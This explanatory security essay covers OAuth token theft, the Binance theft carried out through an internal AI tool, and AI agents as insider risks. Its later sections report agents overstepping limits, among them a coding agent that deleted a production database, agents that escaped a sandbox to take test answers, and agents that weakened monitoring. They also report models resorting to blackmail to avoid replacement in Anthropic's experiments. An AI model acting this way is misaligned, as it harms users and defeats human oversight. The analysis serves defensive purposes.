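The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) describes how another group phoned employees and talked them into approving a malicious app. It warns that an app approved this way bypasses multi-factor login, password resets and login monitoring. Because Salesforce itself issued the token, the app's activity can look like that of a trusted integration. A token stolen from an honest supplier gets past the same defences.

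Changing Dana's password may therefore do nothing. Trend Micro says OAuth tokens survive password changes and companies rarely audit them after first approving them. Someone has to revoke the token itself. Salesloft could do this for all its OAuth customers at once by changing the keys that identified Drift to other services. Customers who had connected Drift with their own API keys had to cancel each key themselves, so OAuth was safer once the theft was known.

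### Administrator approval and smaller scopes

Vercel could have prevented the employee's grant with a setting in Google Workspace. Averlon, a security vendor, says administrators can block outside apps by default and then allow particular ones, either fully or for specific kinds of Google data. It says this would have stopped the first authorization. That is right if the administrator would have refused Context.ai or limited its access, but an administrator who approves whatever employees ask for would have allowed the same token to be issued.

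Requiring approval would have done little to protect Drift's customers, because they had deliberately connected a product they used. Since September 2025, Salesforce has blocked ordinary users from connecting apps that their company hasn't installed, according to Chili Piper, which sells scheduling software for sales teams. That is a sensible defence against the fake apps in the FBI's warning, but Salesloft would still have held a token for any company that had installed Drift.

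Narrower permissions would have helped more. Pylon, another supplier, gives an example in *What Salesforce integration architecture and permissions do you recommend?* Its main integration uses a separate Salesforce account that can create, read and edit customer accounts and contacts, but can only read user and organisation records. It doesn't need permission to modify all data, and the listed permissions don't include support cases. If Cloudflare's token had carried only these permissions, the attacker could still have stolen contact details, but not the case text that contained 104 tokens.

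Drift may not have worked for every customer with so little access, because some may have wanted it to look up or open support cases. But a company that used it only to pass sales enquiries to a salesperson probably didn't need to give it access to old support cases.

In *Requesting Minimum Scopes*, Google also says that developers must justify each scope, and it discusses replacing broad file permissions with drive.file, which covers only files that a user creates or opens with the app. That would often be enough for a tool that makes presentations. But a developer who wants an agent to find the right figures anywhere in a user's files has a decent argument for requesting access to all of them, and the user has the usual reasons to grant it.

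SpecterOps' *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can’t Wait* (2026) argues that broad permissions don't fully explain the breach. SpecterOps sells software that maps how attackers can move between accounts, so it has a reason to stress the later steps. Still, the "Allow All" grant doesn't explain why an employee's account led to customers' keys, and an attacker who had stolen the employee's laptop might have followed the same route. Better separation inside Vercel would have reduced the damage from either attack. But a smaller grant would have protected against this attack at the earliest point, without anyone having to know the route.

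### Expiry

Larsen and colleagues advise Salesforce customers to set time limits on sessions, and Cloudflare decided to replace its integration secrets every week. Nearly four days and 13 hours passed between the attacker's first login to Cloudflare's Salesforce account and the bulk export. A weekly replacement at a random time would have had about a 65% chance of falling in that period (4.54 days divided by 7), when it might have prevented the export.

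That is an upper estimate of the benefit, because the attacker might have stolen the replacement token as well. It would have gone to Drift, where Mandiant dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. A faster attacker could also have finished on the first day, since the export took about three minutes.

Expiry is more useful for forgotten connections. If someone tries an AI tool in June and never opens it again, there is no reason for its token to work the following March. The time limit has to apply to the refresh token or the consent, because an access token that expires every hour offers little protection if the thief also has the refresh token. Even Pylon's fairly narrow integration requests a scope that lets it keep access while the user is offline.

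### Limits by network address

Okta's case is the best evidence for any of these settings, because the attacker tried a real stolen token and it failed. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) credits a rule that let its Salesforce account accept connections only from approved network addresses. The attacker connected from an unapproved address, so Salesforce refused the connection. Okta used the incident to promote some of its own products, but the setting it credits is a Salesforce feature, which makes the claim more convincing.

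This kind of rule works well for suppliers because their servers usually connect from a small, stable set of addresses. Drift had published its list before the attack, so other customers could have set the same rule. Okta says that setting up these limits for both staff and programs took significant effort, and that many other software suppliers don't offer them.

The list of approved addresses also has to be precise. One of the addresses the attacker used against Cloudflare belonged to Amazon's cloud, where Drift also ran, so a rule that allowed all of Amazon's addresses would have let the attacker in. Address limits work very well once a stolen token has left the supplier, but they give hardly any protection against a thief who can send requests from the supplier's own servers, because those requests come from an approved address.

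Binding a token to the program that requested it has a similar limit. One method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, requires the program to prove with every request that it has a private key, so a copied token is useless without the key. But a thief can take both if the supplier stores them in the same place.

### Would an ordinary integration have failed the same way?

Neither attacker needed to trick a model. The Drift attacker didn't use the chatbot's conversations to carry out the theft, and Context.ai's agents weren't at fault. A sceptic could fairly say that both were cloud software incidents, and that putting them under AI security only makes an old problem sound new.

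Later cases support the sceptic. In October and November 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, which sells software for managing customer relationships, and used them against Salesforce accounts. Okta puts the number of organisations affected at more than 200. Gainsight's product is not an AI chat agent, but the method was much the same. A similar attack took place on 11 June 2026 at Klue, which sells market-intelligence software. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* says an attacker used a stolen GitHub token to add code that collected customers' Salesforce tokens. Salesforce raised the alarm the next day, and Klue cut off the access that morning.

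For Drift, the objection is mostly right. A website chat box staffed by people would also need to save enquiries in Salesforce, so its supplier would also need a token. Google and Salesloft describe the data the attacker read but don't link any of that access to Drift's use of AI. Calling this an "AI breach" does very little to help a company avoid the next one.

Context.ai is a better example of AI changing how much access a product gets. A conventional presentation program can work on the file its user has open, but an agent that gathers material and acts across a person's other applications needs permissions in those too. Context.ai may not have needed everything in "Allow All", but its product gave the employee a reason to grant access that would have been hard to justify for an ordinary slide editor.

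AI has also increased the number of these requests. Material Security's *The OAuth & Google Workspace Risk Report* found that 91% of the AI apps in 20 companies' Google Workspace environments had appeared in the previous 16 months. Across AI and other apps, it counted 8,968 grants with full access to Google Drive, or about 450 per environment. Material Security sells protection for Workspace, and its small sample may not be typical. Still, the finding is consistent with how the Vercel employee signed up, and with Okta's survey, in which half of office workers admitted using AI tools without approval.

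Rauch also said he strongly suspected that AI had "significantly accelerated" the attackers, citing their speed and their knowledge of Vercel's systems. This remains a guess, because ordinary scripts can also work very quickly and a skilled attacker could have read Vercel's public documentation beforehand.

Although AI products didn't create the weakness, they can lead people to hand over more access, and to do so without telling anyone. Suppose Dana wants an agent to turn her renewal brief into slides. Her company could block unapproved apps, review this one quickly, and allow it to open only the files she picks. If someone later steals her token from the supplier, they get the brief and anything else she opened with the tool, but not the rest of her files or her mailbox.

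## Binance: an internal AI tool as a route between employees

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in what was probably the largest cryptocurrency theft in history. They found the token they needed on an engineer's own computer, which they reached with the help of one of Binance's internal AI tools. Salesloft and Context.ai, by contrast, lost tokens that they held for other people.

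Lateral movement is an intruder's spread from one internal account or machine to another. Attackers usually need it because the first computer they get into rarely has what they want. In October, Binance's attackers spread from the computer of an engineer who apparently didn't work on the wallets.

### From a search advert to the wallets

Binance published its initial findings on 3 November. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, quotes them at length, and Markovic (2026), in *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist*, adds some details. The attack went through three engineers, labelled A, B and C:

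1. In June, engineer A, who worked on the systems that run the wallets, went looking for an AI coding tool and clicked a malicious search advert. He installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned his role and his colleagues' names.
2. In September, someone posing as a project director contacted engineer B through a genuine job site. After a video interview with the "CEO" of a company that didn't exist, B downloaded a coding test onto his work computer. The test contained malware that Binance's security software failed to detect.
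3. On 20 October, the attackers used B's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of the computers of engineers A and C, who both worked on the wallets. On A's computer they found a token with permission to deploy containers. A container is a packaged program that runs on a company's servers, so the token let them run their own code inside Binance.
4. On 29 October, they logged in to C's computer, used the credentials stolen from A to deploy a container, and ran a script that reached the wallet-signing service.

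The signing service authorises transfers with Binance's private keys, the secret codes that control a wallet. The attackers could get the service to sign transfers for them, so they didn't have to steal the keys. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, posted on 30 October, reported no evidence of a key leak. The attack is close to the confused deputy problem, with the signing service in place of the compiler.

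Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five of Binance's hot wallets (wallets connected to the internet) sent 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, to the attackers. On the Ethereum blockchain, the attackers used EIP-7702, which lets an account authorise a program to act for it. 龙's *币安惊魂夜*, a Chinese-language reconstruction from public blockchain data, reports that the attackers had rehearsed this twice on test wallets. At 20:20:59 they submitted 50 signed authorisations for one Binance wallet, and they emptied it 3 minutes and 24 seconds later.

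The attackers needed 50 authorisations because each works for only one transaction number in a wallet's sequence. A busy wallet uses up numbers too quickly for an outsider to predict the right one, so the attackers covered 50 in a row and waited for one to match. In all, about $6.3 billion left eight blockchains in roughly 40 minutes.

### The response and the North Korean denial

Binance suspended withdrawals after an internal alert about large transfers, but this couldn't stop the theft completely because the authorisations let the attackers move money outside the normal withdrawal system. According to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026), no single private key could cancel the authorisations immediately, so Binance had to work out a new procedure during the attack. The last unauthorised transfer, of 2,961.9 ether, went through at 23:56 UTC.

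That transfer was less than 2% of the 167,464 ether the attackers took in the first sweep. A faster way to cancel the authorisations would have helped at the end, but most of the money was gone before anyone could reasonably have understood what was happening.

By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Frozen money may not be recovered, and the figure could change as Binance checks its accounts. Binance promised to cover all customer losses, and by 31 October it had replaced 98% of the affected assets in its reserves.

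The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group that it also ties to the $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) reports that Kim Yo-jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, called the finding a "grave political provocation". The fake interviews fit the FBI's account, since researchers have warned for years about North Korean hackers using them, but they are weak evidence on their own because other groups can copy a well-known method. Binance said it had blocked 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026.

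### What Binance has said about the AI tool

Binance has said very little about the AI tool. It was internal, and on 20 October the attackers used it together with B's computer to gain control of two more engineers' computers. Binance also lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. That wording suggests they tampered with the tool rather than merely using it as B would have, but it is too little evidence for a firm conclusion.

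None of the detailed coverage names the tool or the model behind it. It is also unclear whether the tool was an agent that could take actions or a simpler assistant, whether it used B's permissions or an account of its own, and whether anyone had to approve what it did. There is no public evidence of a prompt injection. The attackers may have given the tool instructions directly from B's computer, in which case they wouldn't have needed one.

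The attackers used the tool to reach two engineers' systems, and nine days later they used stolen credentials to reach the signing service. Some reports make the tool sound more important than Binance's account does. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) gives the correct sequence in its timeline, but begins by saying the attackers used the tool "to take control of the exchange's wallets".

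The independent review may eventually explain more. *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reported on 24 November that Binance had hired Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains to review its security procedures. Two days later, *Vietnamese cybersecurity firm selected to review Binance security after $6.3bn heist* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) described Verichains' part as a comprehensive independent review. None of the three appears to have published findings yet. A review of security procedures could leave out how the tool gave the attackers control, unless Binance asks the reviewers to reconstruct the attack and lets them publish the result.

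### If the AI tool could act only on its user's machine

If the tool had been unable to affect anything outside B's computer, the attackers would probably have lost the route they used on 20 October. B's computer isn't known to have held a deployment token, so they would still have needed to get to A or someone like him. How much this limit would have helped depends on how the tool gave them control. The possibilities below are guesses.

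| How the tool might have given the attackers control | Would limiting it to B's computer have stopped this? |
|---|---|
| It could run commands on colleagues' computers | Yes |
| It let users change shared instructions or add-ons, which then ran on colleagues' computers | Only if the limit also covered shared material |
| It could find passwords or tokens in company systems, which the attackers used to log in to colleagues' computers | No, unless it also lost access to those systems |
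| It helped the attackers write a convincing message to a colleague | No |

The first two would be failures specific to the tool's design. In the third, the AI would mostly have sped up the search for secrets that a patient intruder could have found by hand. In the fourth, any other chatbot would have worked just as well.

Even a perfect limit might only have delayed the theft. The attackers had been targeting Binance since June and had already recovered from losing A's first computer. They could also have tried B's email and chat accounts, if he was logged in to them. But a delay could have helped, because every extra attempt would have given Binance another chance to notice the malware.

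### If the deployment token had expired

The attackers took over A's computer nine days before the theft. If they copied the token that day, a token that lasted a week or less would have expired by 29 October. A 30-day token copied at a random point in its life would have had about a 30% chance of expiring before the theft.

The token was probably at most about four months old, since Binance says it replaced all of A's related credentials in June.

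Expiry alone is still a weak defence, because the attackers controlled A's computer. If they kept that control until 29 October, they could have waited for A to get a new token and copied that too. The same problem limited the value of weekly replacement in the Drift case. Short-lived tokens would have been a much better defence if A had needed to touch a physical security key to get each one, and if each token had worked only for the deployment he was about to make. The attackers would then have had to act while A was working and probably take over his session.

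The token's permissions may have mattered more than its age. Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, calls the deployment permission "over-broad" in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Binance hasn't published the token's scope, so this is hard to check. A's job presumably included deploying containers and may have required some broad access. But if A could deploy an unreviewed container with access to the signing service without anyone else's approval, the permission was too broad for a system that controlled billions of dollars.

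### If the signing service had required a second approval

A second approval had the best chance of preventing the theft. Binance can't have a person approve every withdrawal, because its hot wallets process many transactions and customers expect their money quickly, but it could require approval only for unusual requests.

The Ethereum authorisations were very unusual. An ordinary customer withdrawal doesn't require a wallet to hand control to an outside program, let alone involve 50 such requests at once. As 龙 notes, Ethereum's documentation warns that a delegated program may get broad access to an account and that wallets must check authorisations strictly. If the signing service had refused all of them, or held them for a second person to review, the attackers couldn't have emptied the wallet in this way.

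This rule wouldn't have saved the XRP or the bitcoin, because EIP-7702 works only on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. Those wallets would have needed a limit on amounts. Suppose the service had paused for approval whenever total transfers to new addresses passed $50 million in ten minutes. At the average speed of this theft, the attackers would have reached the limit in about 19 seconds. They could have stayed just below it, but four hours at that pace would have given them at most $1.2 billion, and Binance would have had much longer to respond. (The $50 million is an invented figure, and an exchange of Binance's size might need a higher one.)

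The choice of approver matters just as much. The attackers controlled the computers of two wallet engineers, so a rule that let A make a request and C approve it could have failed. The approver, preferably someone from another team, would need to use a separate device and see the amount and destination on a screen that the attackers couldn't alter.

The signing service itself would also have to run the check, because a check in the normal withdrawal system would not have stopped attackers who bypassed that system. Similarly, a rule in the host of Dana's agent would not stop attackers who bypass the host.

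### Does the AI tool deserve the blame?

Segal argues that the only new thing about the attack was that the victim's own AI tool became part of it. The attackers otherwise relied on a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and the deployment permission, and "none of it required a model," he says. He calls the attack the first large incident in which the public record even raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

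Segal doesn't explain how the AI tool worked. His company sells a system that looks for suspicious activity during video calls, so he has a commercial reason to talk about fake interviews, but no obvious one to stress the AI tool.

Even "the only novelty" may overstate AI's role. Attackers have long used shared administration software to move from one computer to another. If Binance's tool simply had permission to run commands on other people's machines, it did the same job as that software, and the lesson about permissions is the same.

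Other commentators mostly blame ordinary failures. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that firms should expect employees to interview for other jobs on company time, and should control what people can download and run on work laptops. He admitted that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without disrupting the developers' work. Segal recommends running unfamiliar code in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. That would probably have stopped the September infection, unless the malware could escape the virtual machine.

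Segal also notes that an employee who suspects a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, since reporting it means admitting to a job search. He doesn't claim that this happened at Binance. But the malware was on B's computer for at least 20 days before the attackers used the AI tool, so an early report from an employee in B's position could be very valuable. A company can encourage such reports simply by promising not to punish people who come forward.

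Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026) blames a different use of AI, vibe coding, which means letting a model write software from plain-language requests. The link to the theft is weak, because A was only looking for an AI coding tool when he clicked the malicious advert, and an advert for any other popular program could have worked as well. B's malware came from a coding test, a normal part of applying for a programming job.

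Binance's repairs address both kinds of failure. It rebuilt the wallet system and the AI tool, including the tool's access controls, and replaced the affected devices, credentials and tokens. It also increased security scans of employees' devices and strengthened the risk controls on its wallet service. The tool's access controls may have been too loose, since Binance rebuilt them, though a careful company would rebuild anything an intruder had touched. Binance hasn't said whether signing a large or unusual transaction now requires a second person.

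The ordinary failures probably deserve most of the blame. A second approval in the signing service could have prevented most of the loss however the attackers got in, whereas tighter limits on the AI tool would have closed only one route to the engineers. The tool could still have been a serious mistake. If it let anyone using B's computer take over the computers of two wallet engineers, then B's blast radius included their credentials and, through them, the wallets. A review of B's own permissions could easily have missed this access.

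## Agents as insiders: harm without an outside attacker

Binance's engineer B is what security teams call a compromised insider, because attackers used the access his job gave him. Companies planned for insiders long before AI agents existed, and several security vendors now describe agents as insiders too. Like an employee, an agent has legitimate access and can do serious damage with it even if no attacker is involved.

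The CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University has studied insiders since 2001. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) defines an insider threat as the potential for "an individual who has or had authorized access" to critical assets to harm the organisation, whether maliciously or unintentionally. Its advice draws on more than 3,000 cases in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable.

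Security teams often divide insiders into three kinds. Malicious insiders mean to do harm, negligent insiders make a mistake or ignore a rule, and compromised insiders have lost control of their account to an outsider. (The CERT guide uses only the malicious and unintentional groups.) In EchoLeak and the Pacman attack on GitHub, the compromised insider was an agent rather than an employee. Negligent and malicious insiders can do harm without an outside attacker, and companies' controls for them only partly work on agents.

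### Vetting and deterrence

To vet cloud suppliers' staff, Gardner and colleagues recommend background checks before hiring and credit checks afterwards, because an employee's circumstances can change. An agent has no debts or former employers to check, so the closest equivalent is testing. Testing has one advantage over a background check, because a company can run the same model through a thousand trial tasks before giving it real ones.

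Test results may no longer apply once the supplier updates the model or someone changes its instructions or tools. Tests also cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

Deterrence transfers to agents much less well. Traditional deterrence relies on people's fear of getting caught and punished, but an agent has no career, savings or freedom to lose. Gardner and colleagues also recommend giving employees reasons to be loyal. In a CERT survey with only 23 responses, organisations that employees saw as more supportive had less insider misbehaviour. There is no reason to expect fair pay or a kind manager to make an agent misbehave less.

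An instruction such as "never delete anything" does not deter an agent either, because the agent loses nothing by breaking it. Training can make bad behaviour less likely, but usually the model's developer has to do that, not the company using the model.

Deterrence still works on the people who choose an agent's permissions. In the GitHub calculation, the developer bore only 2% of the cost of a leak. A company could raise that share by making a named person accountable for each agent's excess permissions.

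### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that one person can't complete it alone. Gardner and colleagues give the examples of two bank officials signing a large cheque, and one employee running backups while another runs restores. They say people are less likely to do something malicious if they need a colleague's help. The awkwardness of asking wouldn't deter an agent, but its action would still fail unless someone else approved it.

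The approver has to be independent, which is a problem if a company uses two copies of the same model. Suppose each copy wrongly approves 5 of every 100 dangerous requests. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve 1 in 400 dangerous requests (0.05 × 0.05). If they always made the same mistakes, both would approve 5 in 100, and the second copy would add no protection. Two copies with similar instructions are probably closer to the second case. It is better to pair the model with a fixed rule or a person who isn't overloaded with requests.

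Gardner and colleagues also warn that employees can easily get around separation of duties if only a policy enforces it. An agent can also easily get around a rule if only its instructions enforce it.

### Behavioural baselines

A behavioural baseline is a record of what someone normally does, which makes unusual activity easier to notice. In one case from the CERT guide, a financial analyst came to the office every Sunday and downloaded 20,000 mortgage applicants' records, taking more than two million records over two years. His employer noticed the weekend visits but thought he was hardworking.

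An agent's working hours are little help in spotting unusual behaviour, since agents are often used to run work overnight. The amount of data an agent reads can also vary widely for good reasons; one that reviews contracts might open thousands of files on Monday and none on Tuesday. Baselines of normal behaviour should work better for agents with one narrow job. If Dana's agent only writes renewal briefs, it has no good reason to open the payroll folder.

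The guide also suggests comparing employees with others in the same role. This works well for agents because a company may run many copies, and one that behaves differently will stand out. But if an update introduces the same fault into every copy, comparing them will not reveal it.

Speed is a bigger problem. The analyst needed about 100 Sundays to take two million records, but a program reading 100 records a second would need less than six hours. An alert that someone reads the next morning would be too late. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) recommends flagging an agent as soon as it reaches beyond what it normally accesses. Cyera sells data security, including a product for agents, but its advice is sound. Monitoring an agent against a baseline is much more useful if the system can block unusual actions as well as report them.

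### Removing access at departure

Gardner and colleagues advise that when an employee leaves, organisations should close all of that person's accounts, change shared passwords and review at least 30 days of activity on either side of the departure. One dismissed IT director logged back in a month later through an administrator account that nobody had removed, and deleted about 1,000 files from a web server. A network engineer at another company created a remote-access token for a fake employee before he lost his job, then persuaded the IT department to activate it.

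This control transfers very well to agents. Turning off an agent's credential is easier than dismissing a person, because there is no equipment to recover and no employee to upset. It is harder to notice when an agent is no longer in use, because there is no formal departure date. A pilot project can lose its budget while its agent's credential stays active, as may have happened with the abandoned pilots in the EMA survey.

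When an employee leaves, the company should also stop any agents that use that person's delegated access. An agent that moves to a different job should lose the permissions for its old one. Gardner and colleagues warn that companies often forget to remove old permissions when people change roles.

### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how a coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the same account from his post on X. The hosting company, Railway, confirms the main events in Abdelwahab's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

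The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, it found that a credential didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. It then deleted the volume with a single request, which took nine seconds. The volume turned out to hold the production database, the one PocketOS's customers were using.

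The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the missing data from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered it, as Tom's Hardware also reported, and Abdelwahab says PocketOS is back up with all its data. Crane had believed the backups were gone because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes them. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere. The data loss was temporary, but it still caused serious problems for the rental businesses that Saturday.

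Crane also published what he called the agent's confession. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. This explanation fits the known events, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a model writes such explanations afterwards and they may be merely plausible. The rules are more informative, because Crane says they matched Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules. The agent had therefore been told not to take destructive actions and deleted the volume anyway.

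### Which permission made the loss possible

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that lead to its services. But the token could also delete any volume in the account, including the production volume, and this excess permission made the loss possible.

Abdelwahab says the token had account-wide access, the broadest of Railway's options, and that customers could instead create tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment. But he admits that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access.

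A narrower token of this kind might not have helped. The limits Abdelwahab describes for ordinary tokens control where they work, and Crane complains that customers couldn't limit which operations they allow. If the custom domains belonged to production services, the token needed access to production, and even a token limited to that environment could have deleted the database. A token that could only manage domains would have stopped the agent. So would a token limited to staging, but it couldn't have managed production domains.

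The agent also needed access to the file where the token was stored. The Daily WTF, a site about programming mistakes, questioned why PocketOS had kept the token there. That's a fair criticism, though Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. A coding agent can do damage with any credential in the files it can read, even if nobody meant the agent to use it.

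An undo period would have been the simplest protection. Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, but its API, the interface for programs, deleted volumes immediately. After the incident, Railway added the same delay to the API. This protects customers whether the request comes from an agent, a broken script or a tired engineer. Leaks have no equivalent protection, because an organisation can't take back a secret once a stranger has read it.

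Crane reports that Railway's chief executive first replied that the deletion "shouldn't be possible" and that the company had evals, or tests of agent behaviour, for this. Railway runs such tests on its own built-in agent, but another company's agent made this request through the API, which illustrates the limits of vetting.

Abdelwahab argues that a person would know the difference between production and staging, and would stop and ask for help after a mistake. This overstates people's reliability a little, since they have also deleted the wrong database. But an employee who hit a login error in a test system would be unlikely to search unrelated files for a token and use it to delete a volume. The PocketOS agent fits the description of a negligent insider fairly well, as long as "negligent" refers to the action and doesn't imply that the agent was careless in the way a person is.

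### Cyera's collection of 188 cases

Cyera has tried to find out how often agents cause damage like this. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and safety research, the security press and online discussions of system failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to select and group the relevant cases, then reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases of damage relevant to businesses, 188 of which involved no outside attacker.

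| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Weak access controls, bypassed safeguards or increased privileges | 59 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Disrupted services or physical systems | 30 |
| False records or hidden errors | 23 |
| Lost or wasted money | 19 |

These add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. They may have counted some cases twice, or some of the 218 may have involved attackers.

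Deletion is the largest group, and most of those cases involved coding agents that could act without asking for confirmation. But deletions are probably overrepresented in the table relative to leaks, because customers notice when a database disappears, whereas a company may contain a leak quietly or never discover it. Halamish and Tokarev make a similar point about their own data.

One leak that did become public involved a startup's browser agent in late 2025. According to Cyera, the agent revealed confidential details of a possible merger, including a rival bidder's name and the price, and then sent an apology unprompted. It could read the deal information and send emails that nobody had to approve first.

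Several cases in the collection look doubtful. Three supposedly separate incidents each involved a $47,000 bill from agents stuck in loops, so some may be retellings of the same event. Halamish and Tokarev say PocketOS lost some data permanently, but Railway contradicts this. They also blame a leak of Claude Code's source code on a fast-moving agent, while their colleague Eisner (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, says the leak began with a developer's mistake. Other examples are supported only by a single user's bug report.

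Eisner's own analysis shows how much the results depend on who sorts the cases. He counted 219 of 500 randomly sampled cases as harm from agents that were trying to be helpful. Data leaks made up 24% of these, compared with 10% in the table above. Eisner says all 219 had a meaningful impact on cyber security, but one of his examples is a laboratory test that, as he notes, caused no production breach.

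The number of cases also rose sharply from December 2025, after only 27 in the previous eleven months. Halamish and Tokarev link this to the spread of coding agents, which is plausible. But without knowing how many agents companies were running, we can't tell whether each one had become more dangerous. The cases are a convenience sample from a company that sells protection against the problem. They are good evidence that agents can do expensive damage without an attacker, but they can't show how often this happens.

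METR, which tests AI models, has a smaller collection with a narrower purpose. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25 cases the agent went beyond its task and tried to hide something. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

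That is encouraging, but most of the public cases came from Anthropic's reports, and METR can't rule out far worse incidents that companies missed or kept private. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

The best-known evidence for malicious behaviour by agents comes from Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" experiments, published in June 2025. Benjamin Wright, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that agentic misalignment is when models independently choose harmful actions to achieve their goals, including actions against their own company's interests.

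Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes the set-up of an earlier version of the experiment. Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's emails, which implied that the company would soon replace the model with a new AI system and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

Anthropic then tested 16 models, including some from other developers. VentureBeat reports that leading models chose blackmail in 65% to 96% of tests when they faced both a conflict with their goal and the threat of replacement. In other scenarios, models leaked defence blueprints, and in the most extreme scenarios, they took actions that could have led to someone's death.

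The model could use the affair as a threat only because it had permission to read emails about it. If it had been able to read only the messages its job required, it might never have learned about the affair or the replacement. Restricting which messages an agent can read would help less against leaks, because the agent may need the sensitive document for its work and could then leak it if it had a way to send it.

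The 96% blackmail rate in the experiment doesn't mean that real agents often blackmail people, because the situation was artificial. The researchers gave the model both a threat to its future and an embarrassing secret about the person responsible. A real mailbox contains thousands of routine messages and rarely that combination. The model may also have treated the situation as a story or a test.

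As an invented example, suppose an agent meets such a situation once in every ten million tasks and chooses blackmail 96% of the time. If it also deletes something important by mistake once in every 100,000 tasks, accidental deletions will be about 100 times as common as blackmail. A company with limited time should usually worry about the deletions first.

The experiments are still useful because they can show how a model behaves in a rare situation, just as a crash test shows what happens in a rare accident without predicting how often drivers crash. Rare behaviour also adds up when many copies of a model are working. At the same invented rates, ten billion tasks a year would produce about 960 blackmail attempts.

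### What newer models do

The blackmail rates are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic changed its safety training after Claude 4 and found that training on a small set of conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma reduced the rate of agentic misalignment to zero, even though advising someone in a chat is quite different from running a company's mailbox.

Zero blackmail is a very good result, but the scenario is now famous, and a newer model could have learned to recognise it without becoming equally reliable in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic has since looked for other failures in simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. These are less dramatic than blackmail but more like the misconduct a company might meet. Because the researchers were searching for failures, their examples don't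 show how common such failures are.

Incidents in the summer of 2026 also involved real systems. According to Cyera, agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to their test. OpenAI had relaxed some safeguards for the test. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes similar escapes or break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot.

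TechTarget notes that several of these models had no malicious objective but exploited an opening that somebody had left by accident. They were more like the agent at PocketOS than the one in the blackmail experiment, in that they had a legitimate task and took an unacceptable route to finish it. Better training may make this rarer, but a company that relies only on training will be exposed when that training fails.

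### Is "insider" a useful description?

The word "insider" is useful because it directs attention to legitimate access. Firewalls are designed mainly to keep outsiders away, so they do very little to stop an agent that already has permission to delete a database. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* argues that standard lists of threats focus too much on attackers. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes such lists, does include "Rogue Agents" that cause harm without an attacker, but Cyera thinks they remain edge cases in the list. The criticism is reasonable, because a company that only asked how an attacker might use PocketOS's coding agent could easily have failed to anticipate the deletion.

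A company could also extend CERT's definition to agents by replacing "individual" with "account", since the definition already includes unintentional harm. Most of the guide's advice on accounts, monitoring, backups and least privilege would still apply.

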